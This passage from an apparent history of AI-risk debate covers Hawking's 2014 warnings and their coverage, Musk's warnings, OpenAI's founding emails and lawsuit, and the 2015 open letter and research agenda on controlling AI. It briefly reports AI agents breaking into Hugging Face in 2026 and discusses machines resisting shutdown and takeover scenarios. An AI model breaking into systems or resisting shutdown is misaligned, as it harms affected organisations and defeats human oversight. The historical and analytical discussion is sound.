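| BBC | Kept, in paraphrase | "Full" AI | Leaves out "But I think" |
| Associated Press | Kept | AI that can surpass humans | Nothing important |
| China Daily | Kept | "Full" AI | Adds the *Terminator* films |
| The Register | Kept | "True" AI | People "will" be superseded, where he said "would" |
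| The Independent | Dropped | "Full" AI | Recalls the May article and its call to avoid the risks |
| Zipkin | Dropped | "Full" AI | Adds Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films |

The coverage kept more of Hawking's praise than later complaints about it would suggest. But every headline dropped the word "full", which distinguished the AI he feared from his own predictive text software, which he had just been discussing. Anyone who read only the headline could reasonably have concluded that he was afraid of AI in general.

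### The replies of that week

For balance, the BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, a chat program that learned from its past conversations. Carpenter believed people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time" and that it would help to solve many of the world's problems. He was more optimistic than Hawking but accepted most of Hawking's argument. He expected full AI within the next few decades and said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. Hawking, too, had said only that AI could destroy people. The two men differed on the likely outcome, and neither gave much reason for his view.

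Ingham and Mollard also asked Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher in Paris, who called the warning "over the top" and said there was no data to support it. That is a fair objection to a forecast, and Hawking's "would take off on its own" does sound like one. It is less damaging to a claim about what could happen, because there can't be data on a machine nobody has built. A critic of that claim has to find a flaw in the reasoning. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, whom they also asked, tried to do this by arguing that evolution had given people a motive to survive, and that it would be very difficult to give a machine the same motive. Bostrom's answer, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, applies here too.

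Most of the other reassurance was about timing. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought full AI was many decades off and would certainly not arrive in his lifetime. Ben Medlock, co-founder of SwiftKey, whose software had prompted the question, told Cellan-Jones that everyone in the field should welcome Hawking's intervention but people should take talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". Hawking had given no date for its arrival. Cohn's estimate now looks too long, for the same reasons as Brooks's estimate of centuries.

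Mark Bishop, an AI researcher who served on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objected in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that computers would never reproduce the whole of the human mind, because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. On understanding, he relied on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a program correctly answers questions about Chinese stories without understanding a word. Hibbard's reply to Searle, that the danger lies in what a machine does, also answers Bishop's points about understanding and consciousness. Only the claim about mathematics, which he took from the physicist Roger Penrose, clearly limited what a machine could do, and it is hard to defend now that AI has settled famous open problems. Bishop made a stronger argument about autonomous weapons, that badly designed systems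 facing each other could, through their stupidity, escalate a conflict to catastrophe.

The most useful reply came from David Dowe, a computer scientist who largely agreed with Hawking. His article in The Conversation, *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, quoted a 1967 warning by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, but wanted many people to think hard about the dangers before they arose. He also expected a sudden change, from no serious machine intelligence to a very intelligent machine "a month or so later". That prediction has not come true. Progress has been fast, but people have had years of practice with weaker systems before getting stronger ones.

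Dowe himself worried about how much people already delegate to machines, in areas such as air traffic control and guided missiles. He imagined one computer mishearing some speech, a second translating the error badly, and a third receiving corrupted instructions, all too fast for anyone to step in. This scenario is closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about AGI.

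### What Hawking said afterwards

Hawking signed an open letter on AI research in January 2015, and that October he answered questions on the discussion site Reddit. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers. A teacher of AI complained that students kept bringing up the press's version of Hawking's views, in which AI was evil. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented what people said, and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but drowns them by flooding a valley that contains an anthill.

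Hawking had told the BBC that people could not compete with such a machine, but he had not explained why they would be competing with it. In his Reddit answers, he gave instrumental convergence as the reason and credited the idea to Omohundro. He also told a recent graduate not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether human-level AI would arrive in the graduate's lifetime.

A year later he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In his speech, which the centre published as *LCFI Launch* (2016), he said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to people, and that nobody yet knew which. He recalled his 2014 call for more research and said, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!" He also warned that AI might develop a will of its own that conflicted with people's, a danger somewhat closer to the film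 version than the one in his ant analogy.

In November 2017 Hawking told *Wired* that AI might eventually replace people altogether as a new form of life (Price, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*). Within days he told a technology conference in Lisbon that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know" (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*). He again qualified his warning, and the fact-checking site Snopes quotes him as saying that AI could be the worst event "unless we learn how to prepare for, and avoid, the potential risks".

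Hawking died in March 2018, and his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out that October. Much of its chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, repeats the 2014 article, including the passage about aliens, and adds the ant analogy from Reddit, so it is less of a final statement of his view than it first appears. The chapter also reuses a BBC reporter's clause saying that Hawking "fears the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans", changing "fears" to "I fear". A few lines later, it attributes to unnamed "others" the belief that people can command the technology for "a decently long time", which is Rollo Carpenter's phrase. It is unclear whether Hawking or an editor combined this material.

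The 2014 article said that AI might bring "great wealth and great dislocation", but the book oddly changes this to "great prosperity and equality", although Hawking had said on Reddit that technology was increasing inequality. The book also suggests that computers will probably overtake people within the next hundred years if their speed and memory keep doubling every eighteen months. Mind Matters (2018), a website sceptical of AI doom, asked why very bright people's views on the subject seemed "so prosaic". In Hawking's case, one reason may be that the text was assembled from old articles and interviews.

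Hawking's view hardly changed between 2014 and 2018, though how much of it he had room to express varied. He thought that superhuman AI was possible, that it might improve itself beyond anyone's control, and that people should do the research first.

### Why the second warning spread

Hawking's fame can't be the whole explanation, since he was just as famous in May, when The Independent put his name at the front of its headline. One clear difference is that the BBC answer contained a complete, alarming sentence that an editor could quote on its own. The closest equivalent in the May article was the warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, which took two sentences and ended with a condition. To get an equally strong headline from the article, io9 had to change the meaning.

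The setting probably helped too. Reporters had come to the launch for a story about how AI helped Hawking speak, and they heard him warn against it. In the months before December, Musk had also called AI "our biggest existential threat", and both the BBC and Zipkin quoted that line alongside Hawking's warning.

Nobody measured how much each of these things mattered, or even how big the difference in attention was. BioEdge's "modest" is one writer's impression. *hawking on the singularity* (spike, 2014), a mailing-list post from the day after the December interview, shows 2,425 comments on the Fox News version of the story. There is no matching figure for the spring.

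The press soon quoted Hawking's sentence apart from the interview. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of British newspapers, found it in The Sunday Times in August 2015, with a report about a letter on autonomous weapons.

In Archives of IT's *Rory Cellan Jones Full Interview Transcript* (2021), Cellan-Jones recalled that people who knew more about AI than Hawking had found the warning "slightly hysterical", and that he had more or less agreed. By 2021, Stuart Russell, an expert "whose field it very much is", had given him pause. Russell, who had signed the article with Hawking seven months before the BBC interview, was telling the story of how Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of releasing the atom's energy the day before another physicist worked out how to do it.

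## Elon Musk's warnings and his quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg

Elon Musk, who ran the electric-car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began warning about AI in the summer of 2014, a few months before Hawking's BBC interview. Like Hawking, he had done no AI research, but he warned more often and in stronger language. He also had the money to act on his fear, and in December 2015 he helped to found OpenAI, which became one of the leading AI companies. He later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made many of his private emails public, so anyone can now compare what he told audiences with what he told colleagues.

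### The warnings

| Date | Occasion | The line people remember | What he asked governments to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2014 | Tweet recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" | Nothing |
| 24 October 2014 | Answer to a question at MIT | "we are summoning the demon" | Provide "some regulatory oversight" |
| 15 July 2017 | Talk to US state governors | "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" | Find out how far AI had got, then regulate it |
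| 11 August 2017 | Tweets | "Vastly more risk than North Korea" | Regulate AI, as they do cars, planes, food and drugs |
| 4 September 2017 | Tweet | National rivalry over AI the "most likely cause of WW3" | Nothing |
| 11 March 2018 | Talk at SXSW, a festival in Austin, Texas | "far more dangerous than nukes" | Set up a public body to check that everyone develops AI safely |

At a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, someone in the audience asked Musk about AI. People were still quoting his answer years later. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) printed it at length. Musk began cautiously. "If I were to guess" at the biggest existential threat, he said, "it's probably that", and he was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be some oversight. Then he brought up the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. "It doesn't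 work out," he said. He said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind. He was so absorbed that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

Musk's caution soon got lost. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had issued his warning "in no uncertain terms". Near the end of the article, Kedmey turned Musk's tentative remark about oversight into a call for an international regulatory framework. But Musk chose the demon image himself, and it fits badly with his request for oversight. If the man with the pentagram always fails to control the demon, government oversight won't help, and the sensible policy is to stop developing AI. Musk did not ask for that, and about a year later he was recruiting people to build it.

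Musk's tweet about a third world war was a response to Vladimir Putin, who told schoolchildren on 1 September 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Putin added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it knew, but the first remark made the news. Musk replied that a war might start because an AI decided a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win. He also predicted that governments would take AI from companies at gunpoint if they had to. In July he had already sent his OpenAI colleagues an article about China's plans for AI, commenting that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the email as part of its case against him.

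At SXSW, Musk said that he was very close to the cutting edge of AI and that it "scares the hell out of me." He also said that the trouble with so-called AI experts was that they thought they knew more than they did, and researchers understandably found him irritating.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, held much the same view as Musk but expressed it more calmly, without talk of demons. Answering questions on Reddit in January 2015, he said that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. He thought they would be intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He agreed with Musk "and some others" and did not understand "why some people are not concerned". Despite his calmer tone, the Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) lists him next to Musk and Hawking among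 the "luminaries" nominated for stirring up fear of an AI apocalypse.

### Requests and predictions

Musk's requests to governments were mild compared with his language, and they hardly changed. He explained them best to the governors, who were meeting in Rhode Island. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* reports that he wanted government to gain "insight" into the state of research first and make rules later. Some of the governors doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. Musk was sure that once people were aware of the facts, they would be "extremely afraid", and he added, "As they should be." John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, said you could have heard a pin drop.

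Musk wanted early regulation for two reasons. Governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong, as they did with cars and drugs, and he thought that would be too late with AI. The other reason was competition. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, quotes him as saying that regulators would have to make "all the teams in the game" pause and check for safety, because otherwise shareholders would ask why their company was developing AI more slowly than its rivals. This is a good argument. It assumes only that safety checks take time and that companies fear falling behind, and it doesn't depend on Musk's talk of demons or on any date for AGI. Musk gave little detail about what the regulators should check for.

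Musk told the governors that robots would do everything better than people, but gave no date. He also described an AI that starts a war with fake news, spoofed emails and false press releases to raise the value of investments in the defence industry. This is Bostrom's paperclip argument with investment gains as the goal, and it is Musk's clearest account of why a machine without malice might do harm. He used a cruder image when he complained that people would not react "until people see robots going down the street killing people", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Mark Zuckerberg shuts down AI naysayers*.

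When Musk did give dates, they were too early. In November 2014 a comment under his name on Edge.org put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. It disappeared from the site soon afterwards. Nothing that obviously qualified had happened by November 2024, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about twenty months after that. At SXSW he said he expected self-driving cars to handle essentially all driving by the end of 2019, at least twice as safely as people, but they did not. He was still closer on the general pace of progress than Brooks, who had talked of centuries.

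### The quarrel with Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, had been criticising Musk's warnings for more than a year before their famous exchange. In April 2016 a New York Times employee emailed Musk's office for a response to some of Zuckerberg's recent remarks. The forum LessWrong hosts the message in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of emails from the lawsuit. Zuckerberg had reportedly called Musk's fears "hysterical". He thought an AI disaster was much less likely than one caused by disease or violence, and that machines would remain subservient "unless we really mess something up".

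That last condition is a large concession, since Musk's whole worry was that people would mess something up. Musk did not address it in his reply to his chief of staff. He wrote that every powerful technology is a double-edged sword, and he mentioned a Microsoft chatbot that had quickly turned nasty. He thought it wise to be cautious and keep the power of AI out of the hands of any single company or person, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

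The public row began on 23 July 2017, eight days after the speech to the governors. Answering viewers' questions in a live broadcast from his garden, Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called it "pretty irresponsible". He did not name Musk, but his target was fairly clear when he said that people who argue against AI are "arguing against safer cars" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight*). Two days later Musk tweeted, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

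Zuckerberg then posted about a paper by Facebook's AI researchers that had won a prize at a leading computer-vision conference. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg argues against Elon Musk's view of artificial intelligence again* (2017) interpreted the post as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject well enough.

The exchange contained little argument. Safer cars are a good reason not to ban AI, but Musk had asked for oversight, not a ban, and his own company sold cars that partly drove themselves. Musk's tweet was only an insult to Zuckerberg, who employed many more AI researchers than Musk did. Facebook's prize was for recognising images, which doesn't show whether people could control a system more capable than themselves. Neither man said what evidence would change his mind. Their business interests were closer than their quarrel suggested, since both had invested in Vicarious, a start-up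 that was planning to build an artificial brain.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Musk had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014. He told CNBC that June that he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" because the outcome might be dangerous. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reports that Roger McNamee, a technology investor, promptly called worrying about AI "irrelevant" while the government was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on fighter planes that couldn't fly. McNamee also thought people would probably ruin the planet before AI worked.

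Google's purchase put DeepMind under Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and then a friend of Musk's. They fell out over AI. Musk gave his version under oath in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, the first day of his testimony against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. He said Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours people over digital forms of life. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told the jury OpenAI existed because of this insult.

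Accounts of the conversation differ. Musk dated it to 2015 in court, while his biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013. The wording of Page's answer about human extinction comes from Musk. According to a New York Times account, which a reader quotes under the email collection, Page described a future in which people merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence compete for resources, and the best wins. If that is roughly right, the disagreement was unusual for the period, because Page and Musk both expected superhuman AI and differed over whether it would matter if people lost. Brooks and the critics of Hawking mostly argued about whether or when it would arrive.

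The insult can't be the only reason OpenAI exists, since Sam Altman proposed the idea to Musk. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation". A month later Altman sent a fuller plan, in which safety would be "a first-class requirement" and five people, including Altman, Musk and Gates, would decide how to use the technology when that was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

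By November Musk was fully committed. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises an email in which he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief". He proposed the name Freemind, to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would look hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. His donations came to at least $38 million, according to Roytburg. OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would not need to make money.

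Three weeks later a correspondent, whose name the court blacked out, warned Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk and his colleagues had been praising openness in interviews. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within the group that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit. Musk answered "Yup". The public message therefore differed from the private plan, although OpenAI told *Wired* a few months later that it might hold back a dangerous technology.

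In public Musk warned about AI in general, but in private emails he was at least as afraid, and mostly of one company, DeepMind. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", he wrote in February 2016, in an email about salaries. He thought the chance of DeepMind creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years. If DeepMind won, he expected the result to be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

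### The Luddite Award

The best-known rebuke came in January 2016 from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for new technology. It gave an annual mock prize named after the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2016) gave the 2015 award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had spread fear of AI. They had won 27% of a public vote against nine other nominees, including campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that had banned red-light cameras.

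Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, singled out Musk and Hawking, though he said neither was personally a Luddite. He thought science-fiction scenarios would frighten politicians and the public into supporting less research, and that people would miss out on jobs and higher wages as a result. He said Musk's remark about the demon "takes us two steps back". Atkinson also admitted it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI as Musk, who had given $10 million for safety research a year earlier.

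Inverse's *The people calling Elon Musk a Luddite are trolling the future* argued that Musk was not a Luddite, since he had just helped to start an AI laboratory. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called ITIF's awards dumb. It also noted that the main award for 2014 had gone to the state governments that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, so ITIF had sided with Musk a year earlier.

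Atkinson's prediction that alarm would deprive AI of funding was wrong. Musk's alarm had already led to a new laboratory, and the company that grew out of it was worth roughly $730 billion by the spring of 2026. People who worried about AI had more reason than Atkinson to regret the warnings. Several readers of the emails on LessWrong make this complaint, and one argues that Musk's fear of Google intensified a race in which DeepMind had previously had no real competitor.

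### Fear and self-interest

Some critics thought the warnings were good for Musk's business. In a 2017 article that KQED quotes, the journalist Maureen Dowd reported the view that he cared less about saving the world than about "buffing his brand". AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017) points out that before he asked the governors to regulate AI, he asked some of them to lift the laws against Tesla's direct sales. But the emails are evidence that his fear was sincere. Musk wrote about DeepMind in the same tone in private, and at first he seems to have hoped to keep his part in OpenAI quiet.

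The more serious charge against Musk is that he wanted to control the technology himself. By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had realised that building AGI would cost billions, and Musk agreed that they probably needed a for-profit company. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*. That evening Musk tweeted that AI was a greater risk than North Korea and emailed his colleagues that it was "Time to make the next step for OpenAI".

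In the negotiations that followed, according to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and "absolute control". His own email of September 2017 is less extreme. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly, and that he would later have a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, doubted that he would give up control. They told him he had shown during the talks that absolute control was extremely important to him. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. Musk told them he had had enough and that they could either leave or carry on as a nonprofit.

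This email is the best evidence on the question, because two people who badly wanted to keep working with Musk wrote it years before any lawsuit. OpenAI's later accusations deserve more suspicion, since he and OpenAI were competitors by then. For example, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* complains that he borrowed its researchers in early 2017 to improve Tesla's self-driving software and then hired one of them.

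In January 2018 Musk told his OpenAI co-founders that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed that Tesla absorb it. They refused, and he left the board in February, less than three weeks before he told the SXSW audience that he was close to the cutting edge of AI. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at "0%. Not 1%", and wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis. He was wrong about OpenAI, which released ChatGPT four years later.

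In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to OpenAI, he started a competitor, xAI, that same month. xAI is a for-profit company and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose.

At the trial in 2026, Musk said that the people building AGI should not need to make money. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute the dangers. He spent hours suggesting that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk acknowledged that xAI was for-profit. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a company reports a model's abilities and safety tests, he replied, "Why would it be a card?" When Musk's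 lawyer told the court that AI might kill everyone, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field, according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die as a result*.

On 18 May the jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had sued too late. It never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called the ruling a technicality and said he would appeal.

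Musk was probably both sincere and self-interested. Somebody who believes that the first AGI will decide humanity's future has a strong reason to want to own it, so his conduct alone can't show how much he was driven by fear and how much by ambition. The pause letter is the hardest episode to excuse, because he was asking rivals to stop while he was starting from behind. He could still have used Altman's 2015 argument that if AI is coming anyway, someone more trustworthy than the current leader should build it. Musk accepted that argument when the leader was Google, but it applies equally if the leader is OpenAI or Musk himself. Each person who acts on it adds another company to the race, which Musk had told the governors only regulators could slow down.

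## The open letter of January 2015 and what AI researchers believed

About a month after Hawking's BBC interview, the Future of Life Institute persuaded him, Musk and many leading AI researchers to sign the same short letter. Until then the press had mostly quoted people from outside the field, so it was unclear what AI researchers themselves thought. The letter did not settle this, because researchers who disagreed about the danger could all sign it. Several people then surveyed researchers and argued over what the answers meant.

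### The conference and the letter

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and Musk took part. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI conference* (2015). This was probably wise after what had happened to the Asilomar panel in 2009. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped organise the event and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH.

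The letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, has four paragraphs. Much of it describes recent progress in areas such as speech recognition and driverless vehicles. The signatories then recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They think AI might help end disease and poverty. The most negative word in the letter is "pitfalls", and the words "risk", "danger", "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear.

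*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER in Cambridge, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. The total later passed 8,000. All three founders of DeepMind signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, and the two chairs of the Asilomar panel, Horvitz and Selman. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, but so did Yann LeCun of Facebook, who expected machines to have no instinct for self-preservation, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who thought one-sided coverage was giving his field a bad name. Tegmark had wanted to find common ground between the two camps, and he succeeded. Because people from both camps signed, a signature is very weak evidence of whether the signer expected machines to take over.

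Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the research agenda behind the letter. The near-term half covers wages, privacy, weapons and the law. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they write, the manufacturers might be sued 20,000 times rather than thanked. They also divide the technical work into four problems:

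- Verification: proving that the system meets its specification ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity: making sure that the specification asks for the right thing ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security: how to stop outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the difference between the first two. Suppose it is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over. The machine does exactly what its designers specified, so it passes verification, but they specified the wrong thing, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory.

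The long-term half applies the same four problems to systems that outperform people at most mental tasks, and it includes Bostrom's worries as research topics. One is how to build a system that does not resist being switched off. Another concerns machines that redesign themselves. Before switching to a new version, such a machine should prove that the new version reasons reliably. But Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot, in the obvious way, prove the reliability of a successor as powerful as itself. Russell and his colleagues did not know whether anyone could get around this.

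They justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy without thinking that their house will probably burn down. The argument is modest and hard to reject, but it supports only a small amount of spending. Research done decades early may also turn out to be useless, whereas an insurance policy pays out after a fire. Some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description the three of them "vigorously contest".

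### The headlines, and Musk's $10 million

Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, lists fifteen outlets that covered the letter, from the Financial Times to Industry Week. Some headlines were as sober as the letter, including CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* and one in The Guardian that used the word "pitfalls". New Scientist described a letter "detailing AI danger", which fits the attached agenda better than the letter itself. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong, since the signatories had asked for more research.

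The wilder headlines came a few days later, when Musk gave the institute $10 million for a grants programme. In the announcement, Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he gave a mild reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He added that he agreed with them. The Christian Science Monitor ran the story as *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. Engadget's *Future of Life Institute* page says the gift is meant "to keep AI from going full Skynet" and treats the researchers' signatures as evidence that Musk was no outlier, although the letter they signed never mentions a takeover.

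Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015). The institute eventually paid for 37 projects, with extra funding from the Open Philanthropy Project. One was a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Another $1.5 million went towards a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. These details come from a press report on the Oxford Martin School's site, headlined *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

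The institute went on to publish stronger statements. In July 2015 it released an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control, and Hawking and Musk signed again. Governments have been slow to respond, and in September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin treaty negotiations, according to the institute. In January 2017 the institute held another conference, at Asilomar, which produced 23 principles for AI research. Nearly 1,800 AI and robotics researchers signed them, including LeCun and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. One principle calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, a phrase that the January 2015 letter had avoided.

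### Dietterich and Horvitz

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University was president of AAAI when he signed the 2015 letter, and Horvitz was a former president. Two weeks later, in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they responded to the "luminaries" who had been talking about a threat to humanity. They described three kinds of risk they took seriously, but wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

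In October they published a longer version, Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in the magazine of the main professional society for computing. It has five classes of risk:

- Bugs. A system that learns has to behave well even in situations that its designers never foresaw, which makes it harder to test than ordinary software.
- Cyberattacks. An attacker can break into an AI system like any other, and can also tamper with the data it learns from.
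- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after the tale of a spell that works too literally. A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it sets off at 125 miles an hour. (In January the car had been doing 300.)
- Shared autonomy. Airline accidents have happened because pilots took over from the autopilot without understanding the situation.
- Economic effects, above all on jobs and on the distribution of wealth.

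Dietterich and Horvitz thought that many stories about runaway superintelligence were variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which people fail to instruct the machine properly. They proposed building systems that work out what people intend and know when to stop and "ask for directions". That would help with a car that takes its instructions too literally. They did not address whether it would also work for something like Bostrom's paperclip maker, which understands its owner perfectly well, although this is the crux of their disagreement with him.

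Dietterich and Horvitz objected on technical grounds that an intelligence explosion "runs counter" to what computer scientists know about computational complexity. For some problems, each extra item doubles the work. A computer that is a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more items, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. If designing better AI is a problem of this kind, each generation of machines will find the next improvement much harder than the last. This makes the old doubt about Good's argument, that the gains might dwindle, more precise. The objection is not conclusive, because such results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and good approximations are mostly enough for engineers. Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that nobody had explored the question formally, and that machines redesigning themselves might still make "significant jumps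 in competencies".

The October version omits the sentence about science fiction. It says instead that computer scientists must keep studying the possible loss of control, even if they thought the risks "very small and far in the future", and that a system with access to financial markets or weapons would not need to be particularly intelligent to be dangerous. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports this warning, because it combined a cyberattack with the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem and did not require a superintelligence.

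Meanwhile, the press had presented Horvitz as saying there was no danger. In a video about a prize he had won, he mentioned the concern that people might lose control of some kinds of AI, and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The BBC's article, *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, contrasted him with Hawking and Musk without mentioning that all three had signed the same letter that month. According to The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence 'will not end human race'* (2015), he had "dismissed fears" of a threat to human survival. His remarks in the article do not include the words quoted in the headline, but they do include a warning that people would "need to remain vigilant". The most extreme version was City A.M.'s *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence*.

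Horvitz did make a reassuring prediction, but he based it on the expectation that people would be "very proactive" about how they used AI. The headlines left out that condition, much as they had left the word "full" out of Hawking's warning.

Some readers who worried about AI made the same mistake. In a forum post about the January essay, one reader quoted it only up to the sentence about science fiction, which is in the middle of a paragraph. Another reader pointed out that the next sentence begins with "However" and is about how much work remains. The poster restored the missing text and changed the post's title to *(misleading title removed)*.

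In March, Dietterich told his university's news service that Musk's gift would pay for important work and that the subject was getting "long-overdue attention". He still thought self-aware machines trying to exterminate people were mostly science fiction. In *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, Stauth (2015) quotes him as saying the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always work". Dietterich thought a takeover very unlikely but still wanted research on it, a position that would be hard to convey in a headline.

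### When will it come, and will it be bad?

People had been polling AI researchers about a takeover long before Hawking's interview. In the early 1970s the AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered his question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 participants thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

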